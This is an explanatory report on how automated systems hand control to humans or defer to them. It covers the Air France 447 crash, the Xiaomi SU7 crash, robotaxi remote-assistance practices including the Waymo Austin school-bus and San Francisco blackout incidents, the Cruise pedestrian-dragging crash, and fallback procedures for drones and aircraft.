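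If ordinary users did the same, handovers would be safer, but Level 3 would offer them little more than Level 2 does. However, the participants were experts on short drives who knew the automation was simulated. They took over by pressing two buttons, so the experiment could not measure how well they would have driven afterwards.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. About three and a half hours later, its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and within a minute the aircraft began to stall. Everyone aboard died. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011 and published its final report the following year.

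The route crossed a belt of tropical storms. The captain had gone to rest, and the two copilots in the cockpit turned slightly left after seeing echoes on the weather radar. Several other aircraft in the area also changed course. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, near the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
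|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
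| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and keeps pulling back. |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

A pilot first responded almost immediately, but neither copilot ever identified the stall. The BEA attributes the initial pull on the stick to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in flying manually at high altitude. It could not establish why the pilot kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on levelling the wings, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud.

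The aircraft also handled differently after the computers rejected the airspeed data and switched from normal law to "alternate law". In alternate law, pulling the stick fully back could stall the aircraft. Roll control was more direct, and the pilot's large inputs kept the aircraft rocking from side to side.

The copilots had little need to adjust the aircraft's pitch. According to BEA, alternate law would have held it practically level without their input unless the turbulence was severe. But they had no clear statement of what had gone wrong. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the central warning display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which might have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

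An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. During that time, the copilot who was not flying read out messages, changed the source of the flight data and repeatedly called the captain. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. The nose came down, but not enough to stop the climb.

The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. He responded by pulling up at least twice.

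The crew's actions contributed to the accident along with these design faults. BEA names the pilot's inappropriate control inputs among the direct causes, and the copilots did not call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure even after noticing that the speeds were wrong. Crews in the earlier incidents BEA studied showed similar confusion. After losing their airspeed readings in cruise, they did not use the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

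The arrangement relied on the crew first controlling the flight path and then quickly diagnosing the fault, an assumption BEA criticises. A crew that fails to control the flight path is unlikely to diagnose the fault. A better handover could have identified the fault for the pilots and prompted them to hold pitch and thrust, the recommended response, before they fully understood what was wrong.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

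On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three people. Roadworks had diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side of the road. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with its assisted-driving function, Navigate on Autopilot, switched on. The following times come from preliminary data that Xiaomi released, as reported in Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

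| Time | What Xiaomi's data shows |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot is on |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

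The warning therefore came about two to four seconds before impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the interval at no more than three seconds. For comparison, it cites the US road safety regulator's figure of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an urgent alert, and Chinese guidelines suggesting at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking control.

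Given the speeds Xiaomi reported, the car was roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h on a dry road takes about 65 metres of hard braking. A driver who began to brake after one second would need nearly 100 metres in total, and one who took 2.3 seconds would need about 140. This driver reacted in about a second, faster than average, but might not have stopped in time even with full braking. To steer around the barrier, the driver would have needed to know where the open lane was.

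It is hard to call a warning this short deference, because deferring to someone's judgement means giving them time to decide, and this driver had time for little more than a reflex. The car did begin slowing by itself, so the warning may still have been useful as an emergency alert. However, the fact that it was logged does not show that the driver had a realistic chance to prevent the crash.

The strongest argument for Xiaomi is that the driver was supposed to be supervising throughout. Fortune (2025) describes the function as advanced driver assistance, and the car had already told the driver to hold the wheel. An attentive driver should notice roadworks without waiting for an alert. Judging by the same record, however, the driver might not have been supervising closely, and the car continued at 116 km/h. A system designed to rely on the driver could have slowed after the earlier alerts,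 or at the first sign of roadworks it could detect.

The data does not show when signs for the roadworks became visible or what the driver was looking at. It was released by the manufacturer, Xiaomi. The car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, told reporters he was sceptical of the company's statement.

### Why reliable automation makes handovers harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable. Someone who has only been monitoring a machine may also not know enough about its current state to act quickly. The person is most likely to be needed when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more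 skill than routine operation.

Flight 447 fits this argument but does not prove it. BEA cites an internal Air France review that found some long-haul pilots had poor flying abilities. But the copilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude in an actual aircraft, which suggests they had never properly learned the skill rather than lost it through disuse.

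For car drivers, losing skill is probably a less pressing problem than losing attention. Someone whose system works only in motorway queues still does enough ordinary driving to stay in practice. But even a skilled driver who has spent ten minutes watching a film has not been following the traffic.

#### Monitoring and training

One reply to Bainbridge is to monitor the driver and end automated driving before they become unfit to take over. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving. A camera can detect closed eyes, but it is much less able to detect whether a driver who looks alert understands the traffic. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, and the United Nations rules include both among the signs they accept as evidence that a driver is available.

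Training can supply skills that daily use doesn't, but flight 447 shows its limits. All three pilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year or so. The exercise involved inconsistent speeds without the many warning messages that the copilots faced over the Atlantic. According to BEA, a scenario pilots expect also cannot reproduce the shock of a real failure. Training would need to vary the symptoms and sometimes surprise the crew. Airlines can require this of their pilots, but few car owners are trained in automated driving at all. Bazilinskyy and colleagues did their study partly to help licensing authorities decide what to test.

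#### Warning earlier or not handing over

An earlier warning gives the driver more time to understand the situation, and it helps more if it includes the reason and the time remaining. Early warning works well for a motorway exit, because the car knows where the exit is. For less certain events, warning earlier means acting on weaker evidence, so the car will issue more needless transition demands, which drivers may learn to ignore. Early warning is impossible for some hazards, such as a load that has just fallen from a lorry.

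The remaining option is for the system to deal with the failure itself, as a Level 4 car must. It then doesn't depend on a person who may be distracted or out of practice, but it has to handle every failure and hazard that a Level 3 car could pass to its driver.

Drivers may still intervene when a car can stop by itself. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, found across four studies that drivers often prefer a different manoeuvre from the one the car chooses, and that this is the main reason they intervene. For example, a driver might steer around an obstacle when the car is stopping in its lane. Karakaya also found that the car could reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances by helping the driver judge the traffic in neighbouring lanes.

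These approaches work best together. A car can warn the driver early when a limit is foreseeable, check that the driver is awake, and still keep enough control to stay safe if the driver responds late or makes a mistake. Keeping that control matters most, because some drivers will be unready despite monitoring, training and warnings.

### Level 3 cars in 2026

The rules for Level 3 cars have advanced faster than the market. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to Regulation 157, which permits speeds of up to 130 km/h. But in August 2025, Hua and colleagues counted only three manufacturers that had sold Level 3 systems: Honda in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany from 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany from 2024. They described all three systems as designed for traffic jams. Nine brands had announced licences to test Level 3 cars on Chinese roads.

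Some manufacturers have since paused their Level 3 systems, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, who cite reports from 2025 and 2026. The reasons given were low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Some of the companies said the pause was temporary and that they planned to bring Level 3 back or move directly to Level 4.

The BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested shows how narrow those conditions can be. Its Personal Pilot system worked only in a queue on an approved stretch of motorway, at less than 60 km/h, on a dry road, with mobile phone reception and a driver sitting upright without gloves. If the queue cleared, the driver had to take over, which happened within seconds in one test. These limits reduce the system's exposure to hazards it cannot handle, but they cause frequent handovers and leave the driver little uninterrupted time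 for anything else.

Experience is still too limited to show how safe these handovers are in everyday use. Hua and colleagues found no Level 3 crashes in US federal data up to 13 June 2025, but only Mercedes-Benz then offered such a system in the country, on two models and in two states. Systems that work at higher speeds would be useful on more journeys, but a car at 130 km/h travels more than twice as far as one at 60 km/h while its driver works out what to do.

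## Asking a remote operator for a decision

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can take the controls, so when its software cannot decide what to do, it has to contact someone in an office, perhaps on another continent. In remote assistance, that person only advises the car. In remote driving, they steer, brake and accelerate over a wireless link. In remote monitoring, they watch one or more vehicles and have to spot trouble without waiting for a request.

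A remote driver needs an almost live picture, because a car at 30 mph travels four metres in 0.3 seconds. An adviser assessing the surroundings of a stationary car can usually take several seconds. Someone monitoring a fleet has the same difficulty staying attentive as a driver supervising a Level 2 car, and has more cars to watch.

Much of what is publicly known about remote operators in the United States comes from seven companies' replies to questions that Senator Edward Markey sent on 3 February 2026. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all said that their remote staff normally advise the vehicles. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo wrote that its agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble. Zoox's staff do monitor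 its fleet, but they give guidance only when a car requests it.

Tesla allows operators more control, writing in its letter that they may drive a car directly after every other measure has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla explained that it allows this so operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

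Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that is close to it. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph and fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's letter gives the fullest account of how a request works:

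1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The car stays in charge and keeps working on the question. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
4. The agent looks at the scene and replies, for example with a yes or no, or by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
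5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now show, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next question, which may come from any car.

The average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo.

The remote operator and the vehicle can each reject the other's proposal. A Motional car sends its agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace with another path. The car will not follow the agent's path if it detects a safety risk. May Mobility's cars can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

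The car's power to refuse is useful only where it has grounds for refusing. In Waymo's example, a car delays taking a suggested route because its own sensors have detected a cyclist about to enter it. The car has less basis for rejecting an answer that it requested because its own assessment was uncertain.

### What the companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey drew on the letters and later correspondence for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report argues for regulation and is best read beside the letters. The delays below are for sending information one way between car and agent.

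| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, including on paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
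| Zoox | Advise, including on paths | 333 at worst |

Markey's office treats the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When a remote operator only gives advice, transmission takes little time compared with the seconds the person needs to look and reply. The scene can change during those seconds, so the car's final check matters more than a tenth of a second of network delay.

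According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that none of the other six companies uses overseas staff, and that the agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States.

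None of the seven companies would say how often its remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that the figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Motional gave no rate but said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since most requests never need an answer.

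Waymo is right about the raw count, but it could publish the number of requests that agents answered and the share that changed what the car did, which Markey also asked for. The disclosed figures are consistent with a wide range of rates. If an answer takes 30 seconds, an invented figure, 70 agents could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every three miles that Waymo's fleet drives. The true rate could be a hundredth of that. Nobody outside the company can tell how much spare capacity the agents have without knowing the rate, though a high rate would not prove that the cars are unsafe. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to investigate, and is working on legislation.

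### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles drove past the bus after the Waymo car had stopped. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it, and there was no crash.

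Asking a remote agent for advice makes sense only if the agent's answer is likely to be better than what the car would do without it. In Austin, the agent gave a wrong answer when the car's cautious default was correct. If the agent had been too busy to reply, the car would probably have waited until the bus put its stop arms away.

The car also had little to gain by asking. It was already stopped, so a correct answer would at best save it a short wait, while a wrong answer when the signals were active would send it past children boarding a bus. Under the deferral formula, with the invented costs and 5% human error rate from the flooded-road example, a stopped car should ask only when its estimated chance of active signals is below about 6%.

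The incident does cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, as Markey's office argues, although Waymo's assurance mainly concerned unsafe paths. A check for obstacles would not flag an empty lane beside a bus. The lane was unsafe because of what the bus's signals meant, which was the subject of the car's query to the agent. The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence played a part. Neither seems likely, since the bus stood still throughout the exchange and the agent was in Michigan.

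Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. In autumn 2025, its cars would stop for a bus and then move off on their own before the bus's signals ended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour caused it to treat the car as being in the bus's way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November to stop the software from prioritising the bus's progress over the duty to wait. Even if the update worked, an agent could still give a car a wrong answer, as one did two months later.

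The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off. Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that Waymo refused, and suggests that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It is not yet clear how many of the incidents involved an agent's answer.

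### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer.

This worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers began to take longer, as Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission. Cars waiting for an answer stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. The company had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

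Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the state's definition as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up in ordinary congestion as well as those stopped at dark signals.

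The remaining cars caused disproportionate trouble. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city's fallback for a stranded car therefore depended on reaching Waymo staff who were busy with the same emergency.

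Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars waited when uncertain, as their designers intended, but the company kept hundreds of them on the road when its agents could no longer answer their requests promptly.

The order in which agents answered may also have mattered. Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking others. If agents answer the third car in a line first, it still cannot move. Smith suspects that companies in the industry have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

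### A queue of 800 cars

Waymo has not published its request rates for that evening, but a hypothetical example shows how such a backlog arises. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each needs help after every two minutes of driving. There are 70 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

The agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If no car had to queue, each of the 800 cars would send a request every two and a half minutes, making 320 requests a minute. The agents cannot keep up, so they are always busy, and each car gets one answer every 800/140 minutes, or about 5.7 minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other 3.7, so about 520 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

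The queue stops growing at that point only because cars stationary in the traffic jam send the agents no new questions.

On a normal day, the same 800 cars might each need help once an hour. They would send about 13 requests a minute and keep seven agents busy, so a staff of 70 would seem more than enough. The questions are no harder during the blackout, but the blackout triggers them all at once, and a system for deferring to agents fails under those conditions if it was designed for independent requests.

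Some staffing research assumes that vehicles need an operator's attention independently of one another. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), for example, calculates how many supervisors a fleet needs by using a Poisson process, which models arrivals that do not influence one another. Such staffing figures can be far too low in an emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. In an emergency lockdown, 147,000 vehicles might need help at once.

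A reliability target can hide the same problem. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) distinguishes the number of operators needed at the busiest moment of a day from the smaller number needed to meet a long-run target. A company can meet a target of having an operator free 99.9% of the time and still have none free for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could all fall on the night of a blackout.

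### Why Waymo's cars now ask less

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars, and it has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in a regional outage would not need to contact remote assistance about dark signals.

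Deferring less can be a reasonable response to a failure of deference. When a single car detects a dark signal on an ordinary day, its camera may have missed a light that is on, so a person's check is useful. In a known blackout, the signal is almost certainly dark, so the check adds very little information at the time when agents are scarcest. Marking the region lets a person make one decision for the whole area instead of thousands about individual signals.

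The large decision can also be wrong, which would affect every car in the region. Some intersections inside the boundary may still have power, and at others police may be directing traffic, as they were in San Francisco that night. A car that no longer contacts an operator about dark signals must recognise the officer and follow the officer's directions, or else contact an operator in that case.

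### Other remedies and what they cost

Using the invented queue, it is possible to compare several changes. The averages ignore random variation.

| Change | Average response time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Cars ask after every four minutes of driving | 1.7 |
| Cars ask after every ten minutes of driving | 0.5 |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 0.9 |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 0.9 |
| Two agents check every request | 9.4 |

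The faster options do not address wrong answers. One way to prevent a repeat of the Austin incident is to let an agent's advice make a car more cautious but not less. An agent could tell a moving car to stop for a school bus, but could not tell a stopped car that the bus was not loading. The stopped car would wait until its own sensors showed that the bus's signals had ended.

The drawback is that nobody can remotely release a car that has stopped by mistake. If it took a parked bus with a broken stop arm for an active one, an employee would have to drive out to it. The rule therefore suits hazards that normally end by themselves within a minute or two, as a school bus stop does. If it had been applied to dark traffic lights, it could have left cars standing until the power returned.

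A second opinion is less rigid. If each agent wrongly says "go" 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so only 0.25% of the time. But two people looking at the same unclear picture tend to make the same mistake. If 2% of pictures would mislead anyone, a second agent cannot bring the error rate below 2%. Checking every request twice also halves the number that the agents can answer, which in the example raises the average response time to more than nine minutes. It would take less of the agents' time to require a second opinion only when the first answer would release a car from a cautious stop where children may be crossing.

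Hiring for surges is expensive because keeping up with the example's 320 requests a minute would take at least 160 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. The company could not recruit them once a surge began, since Motional's training takes about 60 days and Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request. After the March hearing, The Voice of San Francisco quoted city supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that Waymo must be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". According to SFCTA, Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity.

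Each agent might be able to handle several cars at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote control at roadworks, found this feasible within certain limits. Its operators were alert and rested, but agents in the sixth hour of a blackout may not be. The paper suggests that the practical limits depend more on how long a car can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

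The other way to match cars to agents is to take cars off the road. Zoox's letter describes staff who monitor agents' workload in real time and can make fewer cars available, bring in more agents or move work to another centre. In the invented blackout, 70 agents could just about support 350 cars. Withdrawing the other 450 early would leave some passengers without a ride, perhaps when buses and trams were also disrupted. Waiting would make withdrawal harder, because the cars would have to drive through the same dark intersections to reach their depots.

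All of these measures assume that the cars can reach the agents. Smith points out that a power cut may also take down the wireless network. The companies say their cars can then pull over or stop safely without advice, which is called reaching a minimal risk condition. Smith doubts that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not pause, should count as a minimal risk condition.

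## Stopping or landing safely when nobody takes over

A car standing in a live traffic lane can meet the formal definition of a minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the vehicle to that state. The definition does not require the risk to be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, makes the same point about SAE International's definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), a May 2026 document on the UN rules for automated driving, uses more modest wording, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

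Under the EU regulation as adopted in 2022, a vehicle must stop safely when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. It should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe, and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may move off again only after its self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

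### Ranking the places to stop

A filing by Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranks the company's fallbacks. The choice among them depended on how well the vehicle could still drive after a fault.

| State of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| Fault in a safety system, still able to drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to the depot |
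| Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| Main driving system wholly lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A car on a motorway may also be able to continue to a planned exit and stop on a quieter road. Designers would normally choose the least disruptive fallback the car can still perform.

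The danger of stopping in a lane depends heavily on the speed of the traffic, so a stop that might only be a nuisance on a city street could be deadly on a motorway. If a driver comes round a bend and sees a driverless car stopped ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly at 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but about 160 metres from 130 km/h.

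Moving to a better place has its own risk. Let r be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car in its lane, s the same chance at the roadside, T the number of minutes until someone collects the car, and m the chance that the move itself hurts somebody. If all these harms are equally bad, moving is better when:

m < (r − s) × T

In an invented example, a stopped car carries a 1 in 10,000 risk per minute of someone being hurt if it stays in the lane and 1 in 100,000 at the roadside, and the wait is 30 minutes. Moving is then worthwhile if the move itself has less than a 0.27% chance of hurting someone. An ordinary pull-over probably meets that standard, but one just after a collision may not, because somebody could be lying against or under the car. Waiting in the lane for one minute while a person checks the cameras would add a risk of only about 1 in 11,000.

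### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of a Cruise car with nobody aboard and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The Cruise filing contains both reports. Exponent's times below run from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

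| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
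| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a fallback that stops the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The software chose its response partly by where on the car the collision had occurred. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. A side impact led to a milder response, in which the car moved to the edge of the outermost lane.

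The software used its latest tracking data to locate the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it.

A map error then contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a side-impact response would have allowed it to stay. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected that position and looked for another.

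After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this response. In effect, the car moved off after hitting something its rules presumed to be a person. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. It stopped the car only because the wheels were turning at different rates. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

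#### Whether the car should have waited

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath the vehicle. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its stranded taxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

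That criticism had some basis, since a stopped car can delay an ambulance or cause another crash. But on a street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait would have added little risk. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

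The EU regulation might not have prevented the dragging. After a crash, it requires a vehicle to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which could include pulling over. The vehicle can resume normal operation only after it is confirmed to be in a safe state, but self-checks alone can confirm this. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the vehicle might have passed checks that looked only for faults. The regulation also lets an operator ask a stationary vehicle to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. If such a request were compulsory after any collision with what might be a person, a human would decide whether the vehicle should move before it did.

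Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed officials on 3 October, although more than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel. Staff played, or tried to play, the full video, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

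### When a drone loses its link

An aircraft has to keep flying while its fallback takes effect. For a drone, the usual emergency is losing the radio link to its remote pilot, and the response is a lost-link procedure that the operator loads before take-off. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. The drone measures the time since it last received a valid signal, and ignores short gaps.
2. Once the gap exceeds a set limit, the drone holds its course, circles or climbs to try to regain the link.
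3. If that fails, it flies a planned route back to its launch site or to another recovery point.
4. It lands there or, if it cannot get there, comes down in an area that the operator chose as unlikely to contain people.

Larger drones can also set their transponders to 7400, the code for a lost link. Controllers cannot redirect the aircraft, so they need to know its planned route to move other traffic out of the way.

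A preset fallback procedure can be dangerous if conditions have changed since the operator wrote it. A small drone that flies home at a fixed height of 50 metres will hit a 60-metre crane in its path unless it can detect it. A drone that took off from a boat may return to open water because the boat has moved.

A drone that loses its control link must also carry out its lost-link procedure correctly. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault prevented it from following its programmed route. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

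### How emergency autoland activates

On a piloted aircraft, the link can be working while the pilot is unconscious. In 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with no response from its pilots before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can fly a light aircraft to an airport and land it without a pilot.

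A passenger can start Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself, and IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) describes several triggers, which vary between aircraft models:

- The pilot has not touched the controls or displays for a long time and does not respond to a message asking whether they are alert. The aircraft may first descend to a lower altitude, in case the pilot lacks oxygen, and start Autoland if there is still no response.
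- The cabin loses pressure, which starts an automatic emergency descent and then Autoland.
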